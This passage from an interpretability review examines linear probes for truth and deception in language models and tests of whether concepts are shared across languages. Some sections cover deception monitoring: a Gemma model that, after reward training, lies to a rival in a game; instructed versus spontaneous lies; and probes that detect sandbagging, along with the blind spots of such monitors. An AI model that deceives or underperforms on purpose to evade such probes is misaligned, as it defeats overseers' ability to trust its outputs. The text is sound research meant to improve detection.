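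Probes trained on each of the five truth types worked on the others but did not detect sycophantic lying, where they scored only about 0.55. The expectation-inverted probe scored about 0.28 on the truth types, probably because its labels were reversed. A probe trained to label true statements as lies will rank ordinary statements backwards, as the second coordinate does in the example. The probe trained on all the domains, including three existing tests of deception, performed about as well in each domain as the best single-domain probe.

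The layer and probe settings were chosen for the best transfer among the five truth types, so those scores are somewhat inflated. The probes may also rely on the word "not", because in four of the types some false statements were made by adding "not" to a true one. The ethical set is a partial check on this, since the model's outputs there state that an action "is wrong" or "is not wrong", and either can be true. Probes transferred to that set as well.

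Probes trained on factual truth types carry over less well to sycophantic lying in models trained to be assistants. In the 70-billion-parameter model, they scored 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base version, which hasn't had that training, and 0.62 in the chat version, which has. These probes used stronger regularisation, a penalty on large weights, which may be why 0.62 is above 0.55. In the Qwen models, the same gap appeared only with the stronger regularisation.

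### A cosine that predicts transfer

The plain cosine between two probes' weights was a poor guide to these results. It was near zero for most pairs of domains, including some that transferred almost perfectly. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* replaces it with a cosine weighted by $\Sigma$, the covariance of the activations in the test domain:

$$\cos_\Sigma(\mathbf{w}_A,\mathbf{w}_B)=\frac{\mathbf{w}_A^\top\Sigma\,\mathbf{w}_B}{\sqrt{\mathbf{w}_A^\top\Sigma\,\mathbf{w}_A}\,\sqrt{\mathbf{w}_B^\top\Sigma\,\mathbf{w}_B}}$$

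Suppose two probes have weights $(1, 10)$ and $(1, -10)$. Their plain cosine is −0.98, which makes them look like opposites. But if the activations have a standard deviation of 1 along the first coordinate and 0.01 along the second, the large weights have little effect on the scores. The weighted cosine is $0.99/1.01$, or 0.98, and the two probes rank the examples almost identically. The truth data varied mainly along fewer than 100 directions out of 8,192, so probes could differ along most directions with little effect on their scores.

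Across pairs of domains, the weighted cosine accounted for 98% of the variance in transfer AUROC ($R^2=0.98$), and the plain cosine for 56%. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, repeated the test with three models and with other concepts, including gender. In these tests, $R^2$ was never below 0.93 for the weighted cosine but was as low as 0.06 for the plain cosine.

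They also proved why the relationship is so close. Let $s$ be the gap between the two classes' average scores, divided by the standard deviation within a class. If the classes are balanced and their scores are normally distributed, AUROC is $\Phi(s/\sqrt2)$. If the native probe separates the classes very well, the weighted cosine is about $s/\sqrt{4+s^2}$. Both curves are S-shaped and bend at similar rates, so plotting one against the other gives a nearly straight line. The fit gets worse with unbalanced classes and falls to 0.79 for difference-of-means probes.

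The formula requires a probe trained on labelled data from the target domain, and anyone with that data can measure transfer directly, so the formula doesn't save any testing. It is useful for diagnosis because it shows that a near-zero plain cosine is not evidence that two domains use separate directions.

### One notion of truth or several

Other researchers have drawn the opposite conclusion from failures of transfer, that a model has several distinct notions of truth. Herrmann and Levinstein's truth probes failed on negated sentences, and later papers by Orgad and colleagues and by Azizian and colleagues found poor transfer and nearly perpendicular probe directions across tasks. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, add that truth directions vary by layer, emerging earlier for factual tasks than for reasoning tasks, and that simple instructions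 to judge correctness change both the directions and how well they generalise.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* argues that general and specific directions coexist, and supports this with two erasure experiments. In the first, the researchers trained a probe on all domains, removed its direction from the activations, trained another, and so on. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on lies about insider trading, and the next four directions also worked across domains. The researchers then removed these directions, along with others common to groups of domains, and trained a separate probe on each domain. Most of these probes worked well on their own domain but performed close to chance on the others, so some information about truth is specific to a domain.

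In the second experiment, the researchers erased everything that linearly predicts one truth type and retrained all the probes. Accuracy fell to chance for the erased type, while the other probes stayed nearly perfect in the domains they were trained on. But the retrained probes now transferred to some domains and failed in others, depending on which type the researchers had erased. In a model fitted to these results, most of the capacity was in directions shared by three to six domains.

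Success in joint training is weaker evidence of a shared concept than it appears, because a joint probe can combine unrelated signals. Suppose two domains have nothing in common, with class differences of $(3, 0)$ and $(0, 3)$. Each domain's probe scores 0.98 on its own domain and 0.50 on the other, yet a joint probe along $(1, 1)$ scores 0.93 on both. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a joint probe could add together many more such signals. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* suggests that its general directions may be sums of specific ones. Its five successive general directions rule out the simplest such case, in which each domain has only one direction, because once the joint direction is removed, any new direction that helped one of those domains would have to hurt another. But five joint directions are possible if each domain has several of its own.

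A sharper test is to train a probe on every domain except one and test it on the one left out. In the earlier example, the probe would score 0.76 on a third domain with a difference of $(1, 0, 2)$, because that domain includes the common coordinate. If the three domains shared no coordinate, it would score 0.50. By this test, the transfer among the five truth types is good evidence for a common direction, since each probe succeeded in domains it was not trained on. The evidence that sycophantic lying shares this direction is much weaker.

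Steering gives another reason for caution. The researchers added each direction to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B while it processed 1,024 factual questions, and measured the log-probability of the right answer minus that of a wrong one. Domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, and the general direction lowered it by 0.07. These changes in confidence are small, and a test of factual knowledge may favour directions trained on facts, but a direction that detects falsehood everywhere still need not be one that the model uses.

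Low similarity between probes can also come from the datasets. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) finds low cosines between the hallucination directions of different datasets and notes that the low values could reflect different types of hallucination or differences in templates, formatting and labelling. The two sides of the dispute over truth mostly agree about which probes fail. Settling what the failures mean would require varying the type of truth while keeping the format fixed, and then varying the format while keeping the type of truth fixed.

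### A perfect score that may come from the template

In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) trained a deception probe on Qwen2.5-1.5B for each of three subjects (geography, science and history), using 12 facts per subject. Each probe scored an AUC of 1.000 on the other two subjects.

However, every lie came from a prompt that invited the model to play a fiction game, while every honest answer followed a short, direct question. As Nyoma notes, the probe may have detected the game, which would produce the same six scores. The score was at least 0.965 at every layer, which also fits a surface cue, since a concept like deception would probably take some layers to compute. The template control described earlier would expose the problem. All the lies share one template and all the honest answers share another, so shuffling labels within each template would change nothing, and the control probe would also score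 1.000.

A template does no harm when it is the same for both classes. Four of the five truth sets in the Llama study put the same request before true and false statements, so a probe can't use the request to tell them apart. For deception, Nyoma suggests training on one way of eliciting lies and testing on another, such as a bluffing game in which the model invents its own lie. A related experiment that changed both the format and the model family at once reached a mean AUC of 0.821, which is well above chance and more informative than the perfect scores.

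### Below chance with the truth still readable

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that the training labels can make a truth probe score far below 0.5 on a deceptive model, so such a score doesn't prove that the model has hidden the truth. In each round of a simple game, the prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should tell an ally the true value and a rival the opposite. One version of Gemma-2-9B trained with rewards lied to the rival every time.

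A probe trained only on ally rounds had an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth on rival rounds at the final layer. The true bit and the answer the model should give are always the same in ally rounds, so the labels can't determine which of the two the probe learns. Jayabahu calls this *perfect aliasing*. The two are always opposites in rival rounds, so a probe that follows the answer ranks the truth almost perfectly backwards, and its AUROCs for the truth and for the answer must add up to 1.

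A joint probe, trained on both kinds of round, scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the truth was still linearly readable. However, this probe had about twice as many training examples, including labelled lies. In the main game the prompt states the bit, so the probe may be reading a retained copy of the prompt. In another version, an instructed model had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers. The joint probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000. Copying does not easily explain this pattern, but that model lied to rivals only part of the time.

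Jayabahu also shows why step 3 of the procedure matters. With Llama-3.1-8B, 14 versions of the instruction to deceive gave truth scores between 0.080 and 1.000 when each version had its own ally-trained probe, but between 0.875 and 1.000 when a single frozen probe was used for all of them. For one version, the refitted probe scored 0.080 on the rival rounds and the frozen probe scored 0.986, although both were perfectly accurate on held-out ally rounds. Someone using only refitted probes would have concluded that the wording of the instruction reversed the representation of truth. Frozen probes can also mislead. One frozen on the stated-bit game scored 0.282 on the version with numbers, where a refitted probe scored 1.000, so it is best to report both scores.

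### From instructed lies to spontaneous ones

Researchers often train deception probes on models they have told to lie, because this makes the labels easy to get. But a deployed monitor has to catch lies that nobody asked for. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compares the two kinds of deception in Llama-3.1-70B. In the spontaneous cases, the model had an incentive to deceive but no instruction to, and another language model judged whether it had deceived.

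| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed | Instructed | 1.000 |
| Spontaneous | Instructed | 0.999 |
| Spontaneous | Spontaneous | 0.981 |
| Instructed | Spontaneous | 0.918 |

The weakest result, 0.918, is for transfer from instructed to spontaneous lies, the direction that monitoring depends on, and it is the best Luikham found across token positions. When probes had to distinguish fabrication, omission and honesty, the instructed probe correctly classified 99.5% of honest responses in the spontaneous setting but only 16% of fabrications and 39% of omissions, mostly because it labelled nearly everything honest. One likely reason is that instructed lies come with an instruction, which a probe can detect instead of the lie. Luikham suggests that the noisier labels in the spontaneous set may have discouraged such shortcuts.

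The deception directions from the two settings had cosine similarities of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, compared with 0.011 for chance, so they clearly have something in common. Steering generally showed the opposite asymmetry, with directions from instructed lies having the stronger effects.

In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) asked whether a probe trained on one kind of lie would transfer better if it used fewer directions. They trained on role-played deception in Llama-3.1-8B and took the 100 principal components with the most variance. They then added components one at a time, keeping those that most improved performance on the target domain. The probe's weights still came only from role-play. On average, 14 or 15 components were enough to come close to a native probe on the two harder tests.

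| Training method | Insider trading report | Sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play, all directions | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Role-play, components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Role-play, components chosen with target labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Target domain | 0.936 | 0.869 |

This supports the idea that a probe can fail by picking the wrong direction when a better one is available. The components that the original probe weighted most heavily transferred no better than the full set. But a search that uses target labels shows only that a good subspace exists. To choose components without those labels, Yoo and Skapars had a language model read the examples at each end of every component and rate how well the contrast would generalise. Using the 19 highest-rated components closed 78% of the gap to the label-guided search on insider trading, but only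 25% on sandbagging.

### Overlap and transfer on the same data

Few experiments both count shared features and test probe transfer. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, did both for toxic text in five languages. They trained a classifier for each language on the SAE features of Gemma 2 9B, then compared the 20 most important features for English with the 20 for each other language. They measured performance with F1, which combines the fraction of flagged texts that are toxic with the fraction of toxic texts that the classifier flags.

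| Language | IoU with English's top 20 | F1, trained on English | F1, trained on the language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.237 | 0.888 | 0.973 |
| Spanish | 0.212 | 0.768 | 0.926 |
| German | 0.098 | 0.710 | 0.945 |
| Chinese | 0.061 | 0.592 | 0.856 |

Ranking the languages by overlap gives the same order as ranking them by transfer, both in this model and in its instruction-tuned version. With only four languages, the two orders would match by chance one time in 24, and the two models are too closely related to count as separate tests. The sizes of the differences in overlap and transfer correspond less well. In the instruction-tuned model, German and Chinese had almost the same overlap with English (0.093 and 0.086), but their transfer scores were 0.722 and 0.599.

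An IoU of 0.237 means that English and Russian shared about eight of their top 20 features, yet the English classifier did nearly as well as the native one in Russian. The classifier used every feature, so it could also use shared features outside the top 20. In the other languages, some of the loss may come from the cut-off, because F1, unlike AUROC, changes when all the scores shift.

*Qwen-Scope* (2026) reports a similar pattern for 13 languages from the same toxicity dataset, using the Qwen3 models. Overlap was highest among European languages, and features found in English worked well in Russian and French but much less well in Arabic, Chinese and especially Amharic. *Qwen-Scope* treats transfer as the stricter test, because the features two languages share may not be enough to classify text.

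Both studies would be easier to interpret if they included the mismatched-concept baseline described earlier. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) compares the 32 most informative features of each probe and finds up to 50% overlap between languages for the same grammatical concept, but an average of 13.9% between different concepts. For toxicity, the equivalent baseline would be the overlap between the English toxicity features and the Chinese features for anger or informal speech.

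## Testing whether the shared part does the same work

A probe reads a model's activations, but the later layers never receive its output. An English toxicity classifier can therefore work in Russian even if the model bases its answers on something else, as Aziz and colleagues' results on harmfulness and refusal suggest. A feature can also be active in two languages but affect the answer in only one. To find out whether the shared part has the same effect in both contexts, a researcher has to change it and see what happens to the output.

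### Remove, transplant, average

In a *removal* test, the researcher sets the contribution of the shared part to zero in every context. If the model relies on one smallness feature in English and French, removing it should stop the model from giving the opposite of "small" in either language. If the model fails only in English, that is evidence against sharing, but it isn't conclusive, because later layers can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

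In a *transplant*, the researcher takes activations or feature strengths from an English prompt and inserts them into a French one. If the French prompt asks for the opposite of "petit" (small), replacing the "small" concept with "hot" from the English prompt should change the answer from "grand" (big) to "froid" (cold). An unchanged answer or nonsense counts against sharing. If the model answers "cold" in English, the transplanted part carries the language as well as the concept.

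The third test averages the activations for "small", "petit" and "小" and inserts the average into a new prompt. If each activation is a common smallness vector plus a language-specific part, averaging preserves the common vector and weakens the language-specific parts. If each language instead has its own code for smallness, the average mixes three different codes, and the model should do worse with it than with an activation from a single language.

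All three tests detect the mismatch in the rotated square, which had a perfect CKA although English encodes size in the first coordinate and French in the second. Removing the first coordinate erases size in English, but in French it erases the difference between kitchens and gardens. Transplanting the English change from small to large subtracts 2 from the first coordinate, which moves the French small kitchen from (−1, 1) to (−3, 1), where its second coordinate still marks it as small. Averaging the English and French small gardens gives (1, 0), which in French is neither small nor large.

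### Transplants in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The antonym study of Haiku tested this by replacing features in one prompt with features from another. Besides replacing the antonym features with synonym features from an English prompt, Lindsey and colleagues changed the word whose opposite the model was looking for. On the token for "small", "petit" or "小", they replaced early features for size with features for heat, again from an English prompt, and the model gave the opposite of "hot" in the right language. In a third experiment, they replaced the features that mark the language, which changed the language of the answer but not its meaning. Merely disrupting the model would be unlikely to produce the right word in the right language each time.

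The synonym features began to change the answer only at about four times their natural activation, which makes the result harder to interpret. The transcoder may capture only part of the signal, or the model may hold the same information elsewhere. Activation this strong might also trigger behaviour that ordinary text never would, in which case the experiment provides little evidence about how the model normally finds antonyms.

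The comparison between languages is more convincing than the absolute strength of the injection. The crossover was near four in English too, so switching languages does not explain why such a strong injection was needed. In another experiment, Lindsey and colleagues changed the answer to a question about the capital of Texas by injecting features for other places. Places that were not US states needed larger injections, perhaps because their features fit the circuit less naturally. If the English synonym features had fitted poorly in Chinese, the crossover should have been higher there than in English.

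English still has a privileged position. The multilingual features for saying "large" act more directly on the English words "large" and "big" than on their French or Chinese equivalents. Those equivalents depend more on features that combine a meaning with a language. The features for English quotation marks also suppress other features that would otherwise suppress "large" in English. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the representation is multilingual but that English is the default output.

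However, sharing does not seem to require a dominant language, since Harrasse and colleagues found shared circuits even in models trained without one. English dominance may therefore affect how a model gets from a concept to a word more than whether its languages share the concept.

### Removing grammar features

*Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* applied the removal test to Llama-3-8B, trained mostly on English, and Aya-23-8B, built for 23 languages. For each language and grammatical concept, such as number or tense, the researchers trained a probe on the middle layer and found the 32 SAE features that most influenced the probe's output. They called a feature multilingual if it was among the 32 for at least two languages.

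Removing all the multilingual features lowered the probes' accuracy to near chance across languages, averaging 61% in Llama. Removing only the top quarter of these features, ranked by number of languages and strength of effect, lowered the Llama average to 64%. A fairly small set of widely shared features therefore accounts for most of what the probes detect.

But the test measured the probes' accuracy, not the model's output. The researchers had also picked the features for their influence on the probes, so removing them was almost certain to lower that accuracy. The informative result is that the multilingual features mattered much more than the monolingual ones. This doesn't show whether Llama would stop producing plural verbs without them, and the paper reports that some features with a large effect on a probe had no similar effect on generated text.

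A second experiment tested the model's behaviour more directly. While Llama translated between English, French, German and Turkish, the researchers held one multilingual feature at a multiple of its highest observed activation. They measured *efficacy*, the fraction of translations in which the intended property flipped, and *selectivity*, the fraction in which no other grammatical property flipped. Changing a single feature was often enough to flip the intended property, though not for every concept, and other grammatical properties rarely changed.

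Efficacy and selectivity are good measures of an intervention, but tuning its strength makes them harder to compare across languages. On more natural sentences, the researchers had to tune the strength separately for each concept and language, and extreme values sometimes made the model repeat one token indefinitely. If French needs twice the strength that German does, the scores after tuning won't show that difference.

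### Averaging a word over five languages

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, used the averaging test on word translation. They started with a transplant in Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers. One prompt called for translating the German word for "book" into Italian, and another for translating the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. They copied the last token's activation from the first prompt into the second, one layer at a time, for 200 pairs of prompts. Up to layer 11, the model still answered with the Chinese word for "lemon". It tended to answer "limone", Italian for "lemon", from layers 12 to 16 and "libro", Italian for "book", from layer 17, so the output language was settled before the word.

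This order fits two explanations. The model might represent the concept of a lemon separately from any language, then express it in Chinese. Or it might represent the concept in a form specific to French, then translate it into Chinese.

To tell these apart, Dumas and colleagues took five prompts, each containing the same word in a different language (German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish or Russian). They averaged the activations at the word's last token and inserted the average at the French word, from a chosen layer onwards. If the second explanation were right, the five languages should have interfered with each other. But when the insertion began at any layer from 0 to 15, the model gave the right Chinese word with high probability, and the average worked better than a single German source. Averaging over different prompts in one pair of languages did not produce this improvement. Five other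 models, including Llama 2 70B and the multilingual Aya 23 8B, showed the same improvement from averaging across languages.

This result is weakened by the fact that Chinese was both one of the five source languages and the language of the answer, so the model might have copied the Chinese word out of the average. In a later experiment that avoids this problem, Dumas and colleagues had the model write definitions in English and French from averages that excluded the language of the definition. These matched dictionary definitions about as closely as the ones the model wrote when given the word directly, or more closely.

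The averaging test is also fairly lenient. Suppose five languages represented a word with five perpendicular vectors of equal length. The average would have a cosine of $1/\sqrt{5}$, or 0.45, with each of them, which might be enough for a model to recover the word. Leaving the tested language out of the average makes the test harder to pass. The words were also simple, such as "book" and "lemon". Dumas and colleagues note that more complex concepts might behave differently, and truthfulness could well be one of them.

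### Transplants that work for the wrong reason

Copying a whole activation moves everything in it, so a successful transplant may have nothing to do with the concept. *Language Defaults Before Content*, from November 2026, separates the possibilities by changing the donor. Qian and Scherrer looked for passages that a model translates well in one direction and badly in another. They copied the last token's activation from the successful run into the failing one, at one layer at a time, and compared four kinds of donor:

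- the successful run on the same passage;
- a successful run on an unrelated passage;
- the average of all the successful runs;
- the average successful run minus the average failing run, added to the existing activation instead of replacing it.

When the successful translation was into English, all four donors switched Gemma-3-4B's output to English at around layers 15 and 16. Overlap with the correct English translation, on a scale from 0 to 100, rose from about 8 to 28.5 whether the donor came from the same passage or an unrelated one. Someone who had tried only the matching passage could easily have attributed the increase to the passage's content.

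Content began to transfer at layer 17. On a reading test with four options, accuracy with the matching donor rose from 0.22 at layer 16 to 0.71 at layer 17, while accuracy with the unrelated donor stayed near chance at 0.26. The choice of a particular non-English language mostly came later. Transplants there switched the output in 44% of cases for Khmer and Chinese, but in only 12% for Norwegian and Swedish. The stages came in the same order in two other models.

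| Model | Layers | Default to English | Content | Specific target language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 34 | 16 | 17 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32 | 18 | 19 | 28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 13 | 14 | 24 |

These are the layers where information at the last token has an effect, but the model may compute that information elsewhere. The switch was more gradual in Llama, so its first two stages are less clearly separated.

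Qian and Scherrer then tried to produce the switch to English with SAE features. In Gemma, the full activations put 76% to 97% of outputs into English at the layer where the switch begins. Interventions on selected features left the figure at its usual 0% to 5%. One might conclude that the model has no feature for defaulting to English, but a feature intervention can only change what the SAE reconstructs. They measured this with the fidelity score

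$$1-\frac{\|\hat{\mathbf h}-\mathbf h\|}{\|\mathbf h\|}$$

where $\mathbf h$ is the activation and $\hat{\mathbf h}$ its reconstruction. Fidelity was 0.90 to 0.96 in Gemma, 0.45 to 0.73 in Qwen and 0.26 to 0.55 in Llama, where it was too low to run the test at all. They warn that this limits what the features can show.

An SAE with high fidelity can still lose the relevant direction. In Gemma, the 50 top-ranked features accounted for 80% of the difference between successful and failing runs at layer 13, but only 48% at layer 15, where the switch begins. Harrasse and colleagues did change the output language through a small set of features in the final layers, but they used transcoders and different models. A failed feature transplant is therefore weak evidence against sharing until the researcher has checked that the dictionary preserves the signal. One way to check is to transplant the SAE's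 whole reconstruction of the donor activation. If the original activation works and its reconstruction doesn't, the SAE has lost the signal.

### How flexible may the match be?

Many causal studies transform activations before intervening on them. In *distributed alignment search*, a researcher proposes a simple algorithm for a task and trains an invertible map that converts activations into new coordinates. The researcher then swaps some of these coordinates between two runs, converts the result back to activations, and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The fraction of correct predictions is called *interchange intervention accuracy*.

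Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be any invertible function, every network matches every algorithm under fairly weak assumptions, so any network would pass this test. They also tested language models with random weights on identifying who receives something in a sentence about two people. The models cannot do this task, but flexible maps still reached 100% accuracy because the maps supplied the structure that the models lacked. Similarly, a researcher free to fit any map between English and French activations could make almost any two representations appear to have the same causal role.

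Researchers usually respond by restricting the map and testing it on new cases. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) argue that a network implements an algorithm only relative to a class of permitted maps. They argue that researchers should choose this class according to what helps them generalise and predict. Rotating the activations was enough to reveal the proposed algorithm in a network that judges whether two pairs of objects show the same relation.

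Some of the objectors' own results support this reply. A flexible map tested by Sutter and colleagues failed on names absent from its training data. Linear maps also followed the model's real ability more closely as training progressed. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) adds positive evidence from tasks that include knowledge retrieval and following instructions. Features with a causal role predicted whether a model would answer unfamiliar kinds of input correctly, and did so better than features chosen without regard to cause.

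But a restricted map can also pass a held-out test for the wrong reason, as *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, November 2026) showed. Suppose one coordinate records whether a sentence is about a man (−1) or a woman (1), and later layers ignore it when choosing the verb. A second coordinate makes the verb singular at 0 and plural at 1, and it is 0 for both sentences. A map that uses the diagonal direction $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ gives the man's sentence −0.71 and the woman's 0.71. Copying the woman's value into the man's sentence adds $(1,1)$ to the activation, so the second coordinate rises to 1 and the verb becomes plural. The model then seems to use gender to choose between "is" and "are", although the verb changed only because the second coordinate did.

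They found such a feature in Pythia-1B, a small language model, with a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. They found a more plausible-looking one in Llama-3.1-8B, where two dimensions seemed to record whether to carry a one when adding two-digit numbers. Swapping the values of these dimensions changed the tens digit as carrying would. Yet removing both dimensions lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random dimensions left it at about 99.1%. Sutter and colleagues add that models can compensate for missing parts, so the small drop is strong evidence but not proof that the model didn't need the dimensions through which it could be controlled.

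Testing for sharing inside a single model can avoid much of this problem, because English and French activations already have the same coordinates. The researcher can find a direction using English alone and apply it unchanged in French, which makes French the held-out case. A parasitic direction found in English could still carry over, so the researcher also needs a removal test even if the transplant succeeds.

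### Measuring partial causal sharing

Causal roles can match partly, so a yes or no from any of these tests discards information. Let $\mathbf v_A$ be the direction found in context A, and let $E_B(\mathbf v_A)$ be its effect in context B. The effect can be the average change in the log-odds of the intended answer over the original one, minus the change that a random direction of the same size produces. The simplest measure of partial sharing is

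$$T=\frac{E_B(\mathbf v_A)}{E_A(\mathbf v_A)}$$

with the same strength in both contexts. Suppose that, after subtracting the random baseline, an English direction for size shifts the log-odds by 3.5 in English and 2.5 in French. Then $T$ is 0.71.

A value below 1 has two possible causes. The French direction may differ from the English one, or French answers may simply be harder to move, which is likely if English is the default output. Dividing by the effect of a direction found in French separates them:

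$$N=\frac{E_B(\mathbf v_A)}{E_B(\mathbf v_B)}$$

If the French direction shifts French answers by 2.7, $N$ is 0.93, and most of the shortfall comes from French answers being harder to shift. If it shifts them by 5, $N$ is 0.5, and the English direction misses much of what shifts French answers. Either ratio is unreliable when its denominator is near zero.

Both ratios can change with the strength of the push, so computing them at several strengths, including the natural one, is better. When answers flip abruptly, researchers can instead compare the strengths at which they flip. By that measure, the synonym features in Haiku had nearly the same effect in all three languages, because the answers flipped at a strength near four in each. Researchers can compute a similar ratio for removal tests. If removing a feature lowers accuracy by 45 percentage points in English and 15 in French, the French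 loss is a third of the English one.

A high ratio is not enough if the direction also affects unrelated answers. To measure these side effects, the researcher can apply the same change to prompts about sums, capital cities and antonyms that don't involve size, and record how often the answer changes in each language. If the size direction changes 2% of these answers in English and 20% in French, it affects something in French that it doesn't affect in English.

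The most important side effect to check for a harmfulness direction is refusal of harmless requests. Suppose a developer adds an English direction to make a model refuse more harmful requests in Swahili, and the refusal rate for those requests rises as much as it does in English. If the model also starts refusing a fifth of ordinary Swahili questions but almost no English ones, $T$ would be close to 1 even though the direction affects the two languages differently.

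## Checking the measures against each other and against behaviour

Interventions require separate work for each concept and language, so most claims that a model has language-agnostic representations rely on one similarity score for whole layers. A different score can lead to the opposite conclusion, so researchers compute several scores on the same models and compare each with the models' behaviour. They usually test behaviour with *cross-lingual transfer*, in which they train a model on a task in one language and test it on the same task in another.

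### Four scores for 21 models

Holmström and colleagues compared four scores on 21 base models (models without chat training) from five families, with 125 million to 14 billion parameters. The ten test languages include English, French, Turkish and Japanese. To measure transfer, they fine-tuned every model on English data for five tasks: reading comprehension, logical inference, common-sense questions, topic classification and finding an answer in a passage. A model's transfer score is its average result in the other languages.

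Two of the scores, CKA and neuron-wise correlation, were computed on sentence averages. The second uses the absolute value of each neuron's correlation, so a neuron that reverses its sign between languages still counts as shared.

The other two scores use single tokens and need no translations. The *mixture score* is the fraction of tokens that fit another language's cluster better than their own. Computing it involves reducing the activations to the principal components that account for 98% of the variance, keeping at least two, and then fitting a bell-shaped cluster to each language.

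*Interlingual local overlap* (ILO), which comes from *High-Dimensional Interlingual Representations of Large Language Models* (2025), looks at each token's five nearest neighbours among the tokens of all ten languages. For language $a$, the *bridge* score $B_a$ is the fraction of tokens whose neighbours include at least three other languages. The *reachability* score $R_a$ is the fraction of the other nine languages that appear among the neighbours of any token of $a$. ILO is the harmonic mean of the two, averaged over languages:

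$$\mathrm{ILO}=\frac{1}{10}\sum_a\frac{2B_aR_a}{B_a+R_a}$$

With 10,000 tokens per language, one neighbour is enough to reach a language, so $R_a$ is probably close to 1 and ILO depends mainly on the bridge score. An ILO of 0.63 then means that about 46% of tokens have mixed neighbours, and an ILO of 0.15 means that about 8% do.

| Model | CKA | Neuron-wise correlation | Mixture score | ILO | Transfer |
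|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| BLOOM-560M | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| XGLM-4.5B | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.03 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.67 |

OPT learned mostly from English text, while BLOOM-560M, XGLM-4.5B and Qwen3-8B are multilingual. CKA ranks BLOOM-560M above Qwen3-8B, although BLOOM-560M has the lowest transfer score of all the multilingual models. The mixture score puts XGLM-4.5B level with OPT, although XGLM-4.5B transfers much better. Neuron-wise correlation and ILO rank the four models in the same order as transfer. Across all 21 models, CKA stays between 0.58 and 0.73, so it barely separates an English model from a multilingual one.

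### Why the scores disagree

Holmström and colleagues trace the disagreement to anisotropy. In Qwen3-8B, at the layer where the mixture score peaks, two directions out of 4,096 hold 98% of the variance, so the score compares languages only along those two. The researchers trained one probe to identify the language from these directions and another to identify it from the rest of the activation. At layers with high mixture scores, the first probe did no better than guessing, while the second was right 96% to 99% of the time. The activations therefore still differed by language, but in directions that the mixture score ignored.

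If a plane held no information about language, the ten clusters would coincide and a token would fit one of the nine wrong clusters best nine times out of ten, giving a score of about 0.90. XGLM-4.5B has the opposite problem because 98% of its variance is spread over 1,702 of its 2,048 directions. Small differences between languages add up over that many directions, so nearly every token fits its own cluster best.

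Their explanation for CKA, that the direction common to all activations inflates it, is less convincing because their formula first subtracts each neuron's mean, which removes any constant component. The other form of anisotropy, in which a few directions have most of the variance, is a more plausible cause. Chance similarity may also contribute, because the chance level of ordinary CKA rises with effective dimension. Capturing 98% of the variance in OPT-6.7B takes 3,477 directions, so its CKA of 0.58 may contain more chance similarity than Qwen3-8B's 0.63. But they counted these directions on tokens and computed CKA on sentence averages, so only scores for shuffled translations, which they don't give, could confirm this.

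*Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) also finds that the result depends on the measure. English seemed to have a privileged position among natural languages with cosine similarity, but not with CKA. The paper takes high CKA as proof that languages really converge, and reports 0.9997 for English and French in Mistral-7B. Such a high score should be interpreted cautiously, because CKA was 0.9999 in the earlier example with a dominant question coordinate, even though the model had scrambled size between the two languages.

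### How much weight ILO can bear

| Score | Correlation with transfer | After controlling for model size | Tasks with a significant correlation | *p*-value within families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILO | 0.90 | 0.84 | 5 of 5 | 0.014 |
| Neuron-wise correlation | 0.84 | 0.84 | 5 of 5 | 0.40 |
| Mixture score | 0.52 | 0.50 | 2 of 5 | 0.056 |
| CKA | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0 of 5 | 0.93 |

The last column comes from shuffling transfer scores only among models of the same family. Families differ in architecture and training data, so a few differences between families could produce a high correlation even if there were no relationship within any family. Only ILO passes this test. It also remained the best predictor when OPT was excluded (0.78) and when Holmström and colleagues summarised every score over layers in the same way. Subtracting the mean activation changed no model's ILO by more than 0.010.

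XGLM-7.5B is an exception. It has the lowest ILO in its family, 0.24, but the highest transfer score, 0.60. BLOOM-560M has almost the same ILO and a transfer score of only 0.44. Fine-tuning may explain part of the gap, because XGLM-7.5B's ILO rose by between 0.18 and 0.29 after training on the English tasks. A low ILO in a base model is therefore weak evidence that the model cannot transfer what it learns between languages.

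A high ILO can also mislead, because it shows that languages mix but not that neighbouring tokens mean the same thing. If every activation were random noise, a token's five neighbours would include tokens from at least three other languages 93% of the time, and ILO would be about 0.97. Shuffling the translations wouldn't reveal this problem, because ILO is calculated without them. In a trained model, commas and digits from ten languages could be neighbours while the words for "small" lie far apart. ILO needs to be paired with a measure that does depend on meaning, such as *retrieval*, the fraction of sentences whose nearest neighbour in the other language is their translation.

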